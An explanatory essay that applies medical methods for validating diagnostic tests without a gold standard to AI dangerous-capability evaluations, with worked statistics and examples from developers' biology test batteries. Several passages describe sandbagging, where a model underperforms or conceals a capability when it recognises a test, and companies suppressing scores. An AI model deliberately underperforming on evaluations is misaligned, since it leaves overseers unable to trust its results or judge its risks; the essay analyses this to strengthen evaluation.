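# Validating dangerous-capability evaluations when the catastrophe they warn of has never been observed

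## What a reference standard does, and why AI catastrophe has none

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. AI developers run these evaluations on new models, and many have promised to add safeguards or restrict a model when the results reach a stated level. But an evaluation can miss a real danger or raise a false alarm, and the score alone doesn't reveal either mistake.

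To validate a new blood test or scan, medical researchers give it to a group of patients, establish by the best available means which of them have the disease, and count the test's errors. The second step is the obstacle for AI evaluations, because no AI-enabled catastrophe has occurred and there are no known cases to check results against. Medicine also often lacks a satisfactory way to establish who has the disease, and medical statisticians have developed several methods for such situations.

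### How researchers validate a diagnostic test

*STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of test accuracy (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), defines the main terms. The index test is the test under evaluation, and the target condition is the disease or condition it is meant to detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. A gold standard is an error-free reference standard.

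In the classical design, every participant undergoes both the index test and the reference test. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, add that the two should be done close together, because a patient's recovery in between would look like an error in the index test. Researchers then sort participants into a two-by-two table, with index results in the rows and reference results in the columns. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Both figures are necessary because a test that was positive for everyone would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

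When a condition is rare, most of a test's positive results can be wrong even if its sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose that 200 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease, a prevalence of 20%, and that a gold standard identifies them all. An index test that is positive in 190 of the 200 and negative in 760 of the other 800 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Of its 230 positive results, 190 (83%) are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same test would produce 19 true positives and 49 false ones, so only 28% of its positive results would be right.

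Bossuyt and colleagues also stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting, depending on how patients present and which tests they have already had. If a study's participants without the condition are all healthy volunteers, its estimates may not hold in a clinic.

### What a faulty standard does to the figures

A more ordinary reference than the gold standard might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, while the index test keeps its true 0.95 on both. This example also assumes that the two tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among ill patients, and likewise among healthy ones, an error by one test makes an error by the other no more or less likely. The table below shows the results for the same 1,000 people.

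| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index test positive | 154 (152 ill, 2 well) | 76 (38 ill, 38 well) | 230 |
| Index test negative | 46 (8 ill, 38 well) | 724 (2 ill, 722 well) | 770 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A researcher who trusts the reference sees only the totals in each cell. The index test appears to have a sensitivity of 154/200, or 0.77, and a specificity of 724/800, or 0.905. Most of its apparent errors are actually errors in the reference. For example, of the 46 "missed" cases, 38 were healthy people whom the reference had wrongly labelled ill. The prevalence still looks like 20%, because the reference happens to miss 40 ill people and wrongly flag 40 healthy ones, so the table's row and column totals don't reveal the errors.

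The general rule follows from equations that Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, sets out for independent errors. Write p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the true sensitivity and specificity of the index test, and Se′ and Sp′ for those of the reference. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp′)] ÷ [p·Se′ + (1 − p)(1 − Sp′)]

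apparent specificity = [p(1 − Se)(1 − Se′) + (1 − p)·Sp·Sp′] ÷ [p(1 − Se′) + (1 − p)·Sp′]

Prevalence appears in both lines but drops out when the reference is a gold standard. If the reference is faulty, the apparent accuracy of the same test changes from one population to the next, as prevalence does.

Independent errors usually make a test look worse than it is, but errors that fall on the same cases can make it look better, which is more dangerous for a safety test. Suppose the same two tests keep their error rates, but their mistakes overlap as much as possible. The reference then also misses all ten ill people whom the index test misses, and both tests flag the same 40 healthy people. The index test now flags everyone the reference flags, so its apparent sensitivity is 1.00. Its apparent specificity is 0.96.

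Even a milder overlap in errors between a test and its reference can mislead. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which the index test has a true sensitivity of 80% and the reference detects half of all cases with no false positives. Comparing the two gives the correct 80% if their errors are independent, but 96% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among the ill. Foody simulated a classifier no better than a coin toss and found that it could score respectably against a reference that shared its errors. He warns that independence is often an untenable assumption, especially where both tests rest on the same underlying phenomenon.

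### What AI developers test, and what they promise

The cheapest kind of dangerous-capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which evaluators score models. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare. But developers may have trained a model on the benchmark's questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem data contamination and says most developers do not track or disclose it. A model may also "sandbag", meaning it underperforms or refuses during a test while keeping a stronger capability that could surface after release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) gives sandbagging as one reason to distrust static tests, and adds that these tests cannot capture harms that develop over a long exchange between a person and a model.

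To remedy this, it proposes measuring what the person and the model can accomplish together. An uplift study does this experimentally by comparing how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. The difference is the uplift. If 30% of people without the model complete a laboratory protocol and 45% of those with it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict a model. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that set such thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, finds the definitions largely qualitative. It argues that "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon is a sensible concern,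 but that consistent enforcement needs a number. Validation needs a cut-off too, because without one, two careful evaluators could classify the same AI model differently. Bossuyt and colleagues ask researchers to report the cut-off for a positive result on both the index test and the reference standard, and whether they fixed it in advance.

### Three ways to lack a standard

Researchers run into trouble with a reference standard for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

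The reference standard may give wrong results, as in the worked example, or it may be sound but missing for some participants because it is expensive or invasive, or because patients refuse it. Analysing only the people who received it then distorts the result, since doctors rarely choose at random whom to send for a biopsy. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues organise the field around these two situations, and they class a condition with no generally accepted reference standard as a case of an imperfect one. That is reasonable in medicine, because patients with a poorly defined syndrome exist even if specialists disagree about which patients have it.

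Nobody has observed the kind of catastrophe that dangerous-capability evaluations warn of. Jackson and colleagues describe the problem this creates for risk models, which turn capability results into estimates of harm. An insurer can check a flood-risk model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes to check these models against, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the models would defeat their purpose.

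In the two-by-two table, the column for cases with the condition is empty, so sensitivity is zero divided by zero. Testing more harmless models would not fill that column. Adjusting for missing results does not help either, because such adjustments rely on cases that somebody did verify. One could still compute specificity by counting every model that no catastrophe has followed as a non-case, but the result would mean little, because detecting a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused would count as a false alarm.

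### A capability now, or a catastrophe later

An evaluation might aim to detect a capability that a model has at the time of the test, or to forecast a catastrophe that could follow from the model's release. The discussion so far has assumed that catastrophe is the target condition. Jackson and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk and that the risk itself depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the target is defended. California's Senate Bill 53, as they summarise it, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A model could be able to give a novice real help with a pathogen and never contribute to such an event, because no novice tried or because the police intervened in time. An evaluation that had flagged the model would have correctly detected the capability, but it would have been wrong if read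 as a forecast of catastrophe.

Medical tests likewise either establish a patient's present state or predict a future one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, to AI evaluation. Concurrent validity is agreement with another validated assessment under the same conditions, and predictive validity is the ability to predict later outcomes. The paper also distinguishes a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a construct, which is abstract and has to be measured through proxies. Suppose a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises goes only slightly beyond that evidence, while the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert goes much further. The further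 a claim goes beyond the evidence, the stronger the evidence has to be.

A virology benchmark can support a similar series of increasingly strong claims: that the model answers questions of this kind, that it would help an untrained person in a laboratory, and that its release will lead to an attack. Developers' thresholds are mostly close to the second claim, which helps validation because people can investigate a present capability with more effort, for instance through a long uplift trial with real participants. The reference standard for such a capability is imperfect, and most models lack one because it is expensive. Medical researchers have a good deal of experience with both problems.

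An expensive trial would probably still have better specificity than sensitivity, like the reference in the worked example. One well-documented success shows that a model can do a task. A failure shows much less, because performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts the testers used. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this makes it hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous. The trial's errors may well overlap with those of the cheaper test too. A model that sandbags on a benchmark may also sandbag in a trial, and the two results would then agree because both understate what the model can do.

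### The patient is a model

The unit of analysis in a study of diagnostic accuracy is the patient. When validating a dangerous-capability evaluation, it is the AI model together with the tools and interface through which people use it. A benchmark may have thousands of questions and an uplift study hundreds of participants, but larger numbers of either only make the measurement of a single unit more precise. Estimating how often an evaluation misses dangerous models requires testing it on many dangerous models.

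There are few models to test, so any estimate of an evaluation's accuracy will be imprecise. If ten models had a dangerous capability and an evaluation detected all ten, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to about 69%. That calculation also treats the ten as independent draws, which is optimistic when several come from one developer and share training data and methods. The population of models also keeps changing. An accuracy figure from last year's models applies to this year's only if the newer ones fail and succeed in similar ways, and medicine's experience with shifts between clinics gives little reason to assume that they do.

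### Four groups of workarounds

Two reviews describe the methods medical researchers use when the classical design isn't feasible. The first is *A review of solutions for diagnostic accuracy studies* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2009). *Evaluation of diagnostic tests when there is no gold standard* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2007), which drew on 189 articles, gives a longer account. The second, a 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, updates that work with 209 articles. Both reviews sort the methods into four groups, the 2009 review by how far each method departs from the classical design, and the 2019 review by whether a gold standard is available and which participants receive it.

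Researchers who have an acceptable standard but lack its result for some patients can adjust for the missing results or estimate them. The 2019 count included 51 statistical methods for doing this, more than for any other problem in the field, but clinicians have used few of them in published work. The methods require a good standard that has been applied to a fair number of cases, and an assumption about why the other results are missing. Rutjes and colleagues advise caution where the choices of patients and doctors, rather than the study design, determined who received the standard, or where only a small fraction of patients received it.

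If the reference's error rates are known, a researcher can work backwards from the apparent figures to the true ones. In the worked example, the researcher multiplies the 230 index positives by the reference's specificity of 0.95 and subtracts the 76 that the reference called negative, which leaves 142.5. Subtracting 50 (5% of 1,000) from the 200 reference positives leaves 150. The true sensitivity is 142.5/150, or 0.95. This method assumes that earlier research has measured the reference's error rates and that the index test's errors are independent of the reference's. In the version of the example where the errors overlap completely, the formula gives an impossible sensitivity of 126%. A slight overlap would give a wrong answer that looked plausible.

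The choice of formula also affects the result. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed data comparing a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy in 261 patients with HIV. The cell test's uncorrected sensitivity was 0.65. The formula just described, by Staquet and colleagues, raised the estimate to 0.89, while a rival formula by Brenner lowered it to 0.50. In simulations with independent errors, only the Staquet formula was accurate, though it could give impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. The paper recommends more than 200 participants when the index test is better than the reference. Both formulas failed when errors were clearly correlated. No one has measured the error rates of uplift trials in detecting dangerous models, and there are not 200 frontier models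 to test.

When no single test is an adequate reference standard, researchers can construct one from several imperfect tests. They can combine the results using a rule fixed in advance, ask a panel of experts to judge them jointly, or use a statistical model that infers the hidden true state from the pattern of agreement among the tests. All three methods require several sources of evidence about the same condition. A rule also requires prior agreement on which combinations of results count as a case, a panel requires members who can recognise a case, and a statistical model requires assumptions about how the tests' errors are related.

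Methods in the last group do not estimate sensitivity and specificity. Reitsma and colleagues include studies that test whether index results relate to other relevant facts, such as a patient's history, later clinical events or response to treatment. A researcher might count how many people with a negative result fall ill within a year and report event rates or relative risks. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues instead include in their fourth group studies of agreement between tests, comparisons of how often each test is positive, and laboratory checks that a test does what its makers designed it to do. They rightly regard the first two as exploratory, since two tests can agree and both be wrong.

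Validating a test without measuring its accuracy requires the fewest assumptions, but it still needs outside facts that people already accept are connected with the condition. It also yields no single figure that settles whether the test is good enough. Rutjes and colleagues nevertheless think this approach is more fruitful when no acceptable reference standard exists. They expect validation to be gradual, and they leave it to scientists and clinicians to decide when enough evidence has accumulated to use the test with confidence.

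## Combining several imperfect tests by a fixed rule

In the 1990s, laboratories diagnosed chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted infection, by growing the bacterium in cell culture. Researchers knew that culture almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Newer tests that amplify the bacterium's DNA seemed to catch more of them, but a study that used culture as the reference standard would count every infection that only the new test found as a false positive.

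In *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, Alonzo and Pepe (1998) suggested using a composite reference standard, which combines the results of several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance. Their rule counted a specimen as infected if culture or a second test was positive, and as uninfected if both were negative. The rule does not use the index test, which is the test being evaluated.

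They applied it to 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. The test being evaluated was an immunoassay, which uses antibodies to detect the bacterium. Culture found 23 infections, and the immunoassay had detected 20 of them, a sensitivity of 0.870. PCR, a DNA-amplification test, found six more infections among the 301 culture-negative specimens. The immunoassay had detected four of those, so its sensitivity against the composite was 24/29, or 0.828. Its specificity rose from 0.977 to 0.990 because four of its seven apparent false positives now counted as infections.

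### "Either" and "both"

With two tests, an "either" rule counts a person as a case if at least one test is positive, and a "both" rule does so only if both are positive. Suppose test A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, test B has 0.70 and 0.95, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule misses an ill person only when both tests do, which happens 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the time, so its sensitivity is 0.94. A healthy person has to test negative on both tests to be classified correctly, so specificity falls to 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. Under the "both" rule, sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 and specificity is 1 − 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.999.

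At a prevalence of 5%, 50 people in a group of 1,000 are ill. The "either" rule flags 47 of them and about 66 of the 950 healthy people, so only about 42% of its positives are true cases.

Those false positives count against the index test. The table below assumes 5% prevalence and an index test with true sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, whose errors are independent of the other tests' errors. Test C is as accurate as test B.

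| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | True cases among its positives | Apparent sensitivity of the index test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.80 | 0.98 | 68% | 0.66 |
| Either A or B | 0.94 | 0.931 | 42% | 0.43 |
| Any of A, B and C | 0.98 | 0.884 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Both A and B | 0.56 | 0.999 | 97% | 0.92 |

Adding test B to test A under the "either" rule gives a worse estimate than A alone. Adding test C makes the estimate worse again, because it finds two more ill people but also produces 44 more false alarms.

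The "both" rule looks much the best here only because the disease is rare. If half the population were ill, it would classify 220 of every 500 ill people as negative. The index test would correctly flag most of them, but those results would count as false positives, so its apparent specificity would drop to 0.67. The "either" rule would then do better, with an apparent sensitivity of 0.89 and specificity of 0.90. So a researcher needs a rough idea of how common the condition is before choosing a rule, which is difficult to get without a reliable way to count cases.

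In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2015), Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues derived the general formulas for the "either" rule. They found that each added test raises the composite's sensitivity but lowers its specificity unless every component has perfect specificity. The composite is sure to improve on a single imperfect reference only if that condition holds and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's. Otherwise, shared errors can make the index test look more accurate than it is, as they can with a single reference. Alonzo and Pepe had thought chlamydia a favourable case because culture and the DNA tests are so specific, but Schiller and colleagues used the same disease as their example and concluded that it does not meet the conditions.

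A rule that counts positives can fail too. Makers of chlamydia tests have classified a person as infected if at least two of four comparison tests are positive. The resulting accuracy figures appear in package inserts approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Hadgu, Dendukuri and Wang (2012) simulated this procedure in *Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*. In one series of scenarios, none of the procedure's 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity or prevalence contained the true value.

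In *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, some of the same researchers later objected more broadly that a fixed rule loses information (Dendukuri et al., 2018). For example, a South African study of childhood tuberculosis counted a child as a case if at least one of culture, smear microscopy, a chest X-ray or a skin test was positive. A child with four positive results therefore counted the same as a child with only a positive skin test, although the evidence for the first was much stronger. Dendukuri and colleagues blame the method's biases on this loss of information and prefer statistical models that keep the uncertainty. They add that the method's estimates still vary with prevalence, which makes them hard to compare across studies.

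Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, are more favourable to composites, mainly because anyone can see how the result was reached and repeat the procedure. They advise researchers to decide before the study which diagnosis follows from every possible combination of test results, and to report how many participants had each combination. Researchers who are unsure of the rule can plan to test how much the findings depend on it. A composite can also have more than two possible results, as in one tuberculosis study that sorted people into four levels of certainty. But extra tests help only if they correct errors made by the others. If microscopy finds exactly the infections that culture finds, adding it gains nothing, so they recommend choosing tests that examine different biological aspects of a disease.

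### When the index test helps to set its own standard

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated is part of the reference standard used to judge it. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on research errors, notes that this happens most often with composite reference standards. In some studies of the blood test for prostate cancer, for example, the test's result was among the criteria for deciding who had the cancer.

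If an "either" rule includes the index test, the test's specificity is 1.00 by definition, because anyone it flags counts as a case. Adding the immunoassay to the chlamydia composite would raise the immunoassay's specificity from 0.990 to 1.000 and its sensitivity from 0.828 to 0.844. Under a "both" rule that includes the index test, the test's sensitivity would be 1.00 by definition.

The circularity can be harder to spot when people make the diagnosis. In a study of heart failure, two cardiologists decided who had the condition after reviewing charts that included chest X-rays. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013) point out in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight.

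Discrepant analysis lets the index test influence the standard in a different way. Researchers compare the index test with an imperfect reference, then run a further test, called the resolver, only on the specimens where the two disagree. In the chlamydia data, they disagreed on ten specimens. PCR, the resolver, agreed with the immunoassay on five of them, which raised the immunoassay's sensitivity to 24/26 (0.923), compared with 0.870 against culture and 0.828 against the composite.

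The procedure can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so the estimates can only go up. Tossing a coin instead of using PCR would have settled about half of the ten disagreements in the immunoassay's favour and given a sensitivity of about 0.94. The procedure also doesn't recheck specimens on which both tests were negative. There were 294 of these, and PCR found two infections among them. Had it found nine, the immunoassay's sensitivity against the composite would have been only 0.667.

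Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, called the method unscientific because it breaks the principle that a new test should not help determine the true disease status. Alonzo and Pepe found that discrepant analysis estimated specificity reasonably well and mainly distorted sensitivity, while Hadgu argued that it could seriously inflate estimates of both. Laboratories kept using the method despite the criticism. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, counted over 100 articles using it in a single microbiology journal over six or seven years.

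It appeals partly because retesting ten specimens is much cheaper than retesting 301. As a compromise, Alonzo and Pepe proposed running the resolver on a sample of the specimens that were negative on both tests and scaling up the result. In their data, retesting half of these specimens instead of all would have increased the standard error of the sensitivity estimate by only 15%.

An AI developer could do discrepant analysis without meaning to. Suppose a benchmark gives an alarming score that conflicts with the experts' impression of the model, and the evaluators investigate and find a flaw in the questions. If they never scrutinize reassuring scores that match the experts' impression as closely, the benchmark scores will match the experts' impressions more and more, whether or not either is right.

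### The developers' biology batteries

Developers already run sets of biology tests that could form a composite. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists uplift trials on acquiring a bioweapon, probing by outside experts, long written virology tasks, virology questions with images, questions about bioweapons, and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. It also lists tests of general biological research, including the LAB-Bench benchmark. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out enough uplift to require stricter safeguards.

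Anthropic's 2026 system cards refer to two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind. A CB-2 model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel ones. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) places in CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

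Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. According to its *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of evaluations and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

This resembles a "both" rule, because a serious weakness in one area is enough for a negative verdict. But a composite in the medical sense must also specify in advance which verdict follows from each combination of scores, whereas Anthropic's summary describes an overall judgement of the evidence. It is unclear from the summary whether the evaluators chose the disqualifying weaknesses before or after they saw the results. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the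 previous report.

Anthropic also classifies new models by their resemblance to old ones. According to *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier card, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed every threshold that previous models had passed, and as falling short where Mythos had because the two models' capabilities were roughly similar. Mowshowitz finds this sensible, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos, it probably also misjudged the models it compared with Mythos.

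OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 are more unusual. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights three. In Bio-Probe, a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability, and accuracy and novelty are graded separately. In a simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results. All three tests are labelled "exploratory", so a fixed rule for a capability threshold presumably does not depend on them.

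The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind is also expanding its biological testing. The 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework pairs early-warning evaluations with an alert threshold, which is meant to trigger before a model reaches the capability of concern. An alert threshold supplies the cut-off for one test, but a composite of several tests would also need a rule for when a model crosses the cut-off on one and not on another.

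The choice of rule would matter because the two CB thresholds probably have very different base rates. If most new frontier models have CB-1 capabilities, a "both" rule would wrongly clear many of them, and a good evaluation that flagged them would seem to raise false alarms. If few or none have CB-2 capabilities, most positives from an "either" rule would be false.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

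The virology questions with images in Anthropic's battery come from the Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions published in 2025. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work, such as why an experiment has gone wrong, and many include a photograph. The respondent must select all the correct statements from a list.

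To set a baseline, virologists answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their specialities.

Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen since. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a range of 0.40 to 0.57 for the models it compares. The same models scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on the long written virology tasks. If the cut-off were the average expert score, all of these models would be positive on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the result would no longer distinguish between them. Scores on the long written tasks are close to the maximum, so those tasks can add little more information.

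The expert baseline doesn't show where a dangerous level begins. Virologists who answer 22% of such questions correctly can presumably still grow viruses, so the score doesn't fully measure what makes them competent in a laboratory. A model could beat them on the questions and still give poor laboratory guidance. In one large wet-lab trial, novices gained less from AI models than one would expect from benchmark scores.

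Checking whether the Virology Capabilities Test agrees with Anthropic's CB-1 verdicts would not validate it, because it is one of the tests used to reach those verdicts. A similar problem arose with protein 14-3-3, a marker for the brain disorder Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, because doctors had already made it one of the diagnostic criteria when researchers wanted to reassess its accuracy. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* (2016) uses simulations to study the resulting distortion.

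### Errors that run through a whole battery

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence on whether AI increases biological risk. Theoretical arguments rank lowest, followed by evaluations run on a computer, uplift studies in real laboratories, and then incidents and near misses. SecureBio leaves demonstrations, such as a striking conversation with a model, out of the ranking because it regards them as a way to present evidence.

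SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has a stake in the argument, but it is candid about their limits. It defends them mainly on cost. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a well-powered uplift study, and evaluators can rerun it cheaply on each new model. SecureBio compares evaluations to the laboratory experiments that precede clinical trials.

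The second tier is broad, with multiple-choice biology exams, long interrogations by experts, and tasks in which a model works through a simulated research project. But the value of combining these tests depends on whether they give wrong results for different models, and several of the problems SecureBio lists could affect all of them at once.

Some shared flaws would make a whole battery of tests overestimate what a model can do. Benchmarks with similar formats may reward the same skill at spotting patterns in test questions, and data contamination may affect several of them at once. A group that writes more than one benchmark may build the same mistaken idea of what is hard about laboratory work into each. In biology, a battery may also fail to distinguish dangerous abilities from beneficial ones. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told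 The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. A model that is excellent at vaccine research could therefore test positive on every benchmark, which is a false alarm if the tests are meant to detect the ability to help a novice build a weapon.

Other shared problems hide a capability, as when evaluators give a model too few tools or prompt it badly in every test. Refusals also hide it if evaluators score them as wrong answers. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures refusals with 542 prompts on hazardous and harmless biology. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) shows that a model's refusal rate can change after release. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A battery run on a publicly available model could therefore record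 a gain in biological skill when the model only refused less often. Testing a version with reduced safety training avoids most of this problem.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because it can make every test miss the same models. Suppose each of five tests misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses were independent, a dangerous model would escape all five about 3 times in 10,000. But if one dangerous model in ten always recognises the tests and conceals its ability, the battery misses at least 1,000 in 10,000, however many tests of the same kind the developer adds. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate of concealment. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its misalignment assessment that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

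SecureBio worries that a company could suppress its model's performance on a dangerous-capability evaluation once regulations or safety policies depend on the score. A fixed, published rule would make this easier, because the company would know exactly which results to lower. This is a reason to keep some tests private or leave room for judgement. But judgement without a stated rule also makes it possible to explain away an unwelcome result, and outsiders would find that harder to detect.

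Naaktgeboren and colleagues advise choosing tests that look at different aspects of a disease. For model evaluations, this would favour a small, varied battery over a long list of benchmarks. The battery might contain one question set, one simulated laboratory task and one trial with human participants, which differ in format and in what they demand of the model. Unpublished data, as in Bio-Probe, protects against memorised answers, but neither it nor a varied battery prevents sandbagging.

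### What agreement among the tests can establish

The most useful result a battery of tests can give is a consistent negative. SecureBio argues that a model is less likely to pose a risk if it performs badly and clearly lacks the relevant knowledge, even after evaluators have made a proper effort to elicit it. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails easy tasks that every route to the dangerous capability requires. It is weaker if the model does poorly only on hazardous questions and well on related harmless ones, because refusal or concealment would produce the same pattern.

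How much a single failure counts depends on how the tests are related. The two chlamydia tests looked for the same infection, so one could catch a case the other missed, and it was natural to count a positive on either. A biology battery may instead test different steps of one long task. If every step is necessary, a model that can't do one of them can't complete the task alone, and Anthropic's appeal to disqualifying weaknesses makes sense. But the threat usually involves a person working with the model, and a trained microbiologist might be able to do the step the model fails, in which case the weakness would hardly matter.

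SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than wrongly flagging a harmless one. That favours an "either" rule for screening, though many of its positives should be expected to be false. The same rule would not be a good reference standard, because an accurate evaluation would be scored as missing a dangerous model whenever it cleared a harmless one that the rule had flagged.

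A consistent positive shows that a model has the knowledge and skills common to the tests, which is enough to justify a more expensive study. It is much weaker evidence about whether a novice could use them in a laboratory. Neither a positive nor a negative result gives the battery's sensitivity.

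## Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

When several tests examine the same people, the pattern of agreement among them gives some information about how often each is wrong. A test that keeps disagreeing with all the others is probably a bad one. A latent class model is a statistical model that uses this pattern to estimate the prevalence and every test's sensitivity and specificity. It treats each person's true state as an unobserved, or latent, variable with two values. It needs no reference standard, and researchers don't have to agree on a rule for combining the tests.

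The table below shows the expected results of three tests on 10,000 people, 3,000 of whom are ill. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the tests' errors are conditionally independent.

| Number of positive tests | People | Ill | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,543 | 1,536 | 7 |
| Two | 1,341 | 1,152 | 189 |
| One | 1,989 | 288 | 1,701 |
| None | 5,127 | 24 | 5,103 |

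A researcher knows the "People" column, and which tests were positive in each person, but has to work out how many were ill. To do so, the researcher writes down the probability of each pattern of results. With p for prevalence and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, the probability that tests 1 and 2 are positive and test 3 is negative is:

p·Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃) + (1 − p)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)·Sp₃

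The part before the plus sign covers ill people, and the part after it covers healthy people. Each of the eight possible patterns has a similar expression, and software searches for the values that best reproduce the observed counts. Multiplying the tests' probabilities is correct only if the tests' errors are independent within each group. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, add the condition that all the tests must correspond to the same underlying disease state.

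### How many tests are enough

Two tests produce four patterns of results. The four proportions add up to one, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Infinitely many combinations of values fit the data equally well.

A third test gives seven independent quantities for seven unknowns, which is just enough information. Four tests give 15 quantities for nine unknowns, and a researcher can use the six extra quantities to check how well the model fits.

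In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter described a way to estimate error rates with only two tests, by giving both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three quantities, for a total of six. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences. If the prevalences are the same, the second population adds nothing. *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (Pereira, Louzada and colleagues, 2012) extends the approach to several tests and several groups with different prevalences, and applies it to Chagas disease, a parasitic infection.

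The Hui–Walter method makes the strong assumption that each test is equally accurate in both populations. Suppose that two tests each have a specificity of 0.9 everywhere. Their sensitivity is 0.8 in a hospital where half the patients are ill, but 0.6 in a community clinic where 10% are ill and the disease is milder. The method estimates a sensitivity of 0.82 for both places and a prevalence of 4.8% in the clinic, less than half the true figure. Because the model has six unknowns and the data provide six independent frequencies, it fits them exactly, and the fit doesn't reveal the error.

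### Working the three-test case

With three tests, a researcher can find the answer by hand using J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J equals the rate of positive results in ill people minus the rate in healthy people. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. Here it is 0.7 for each test.

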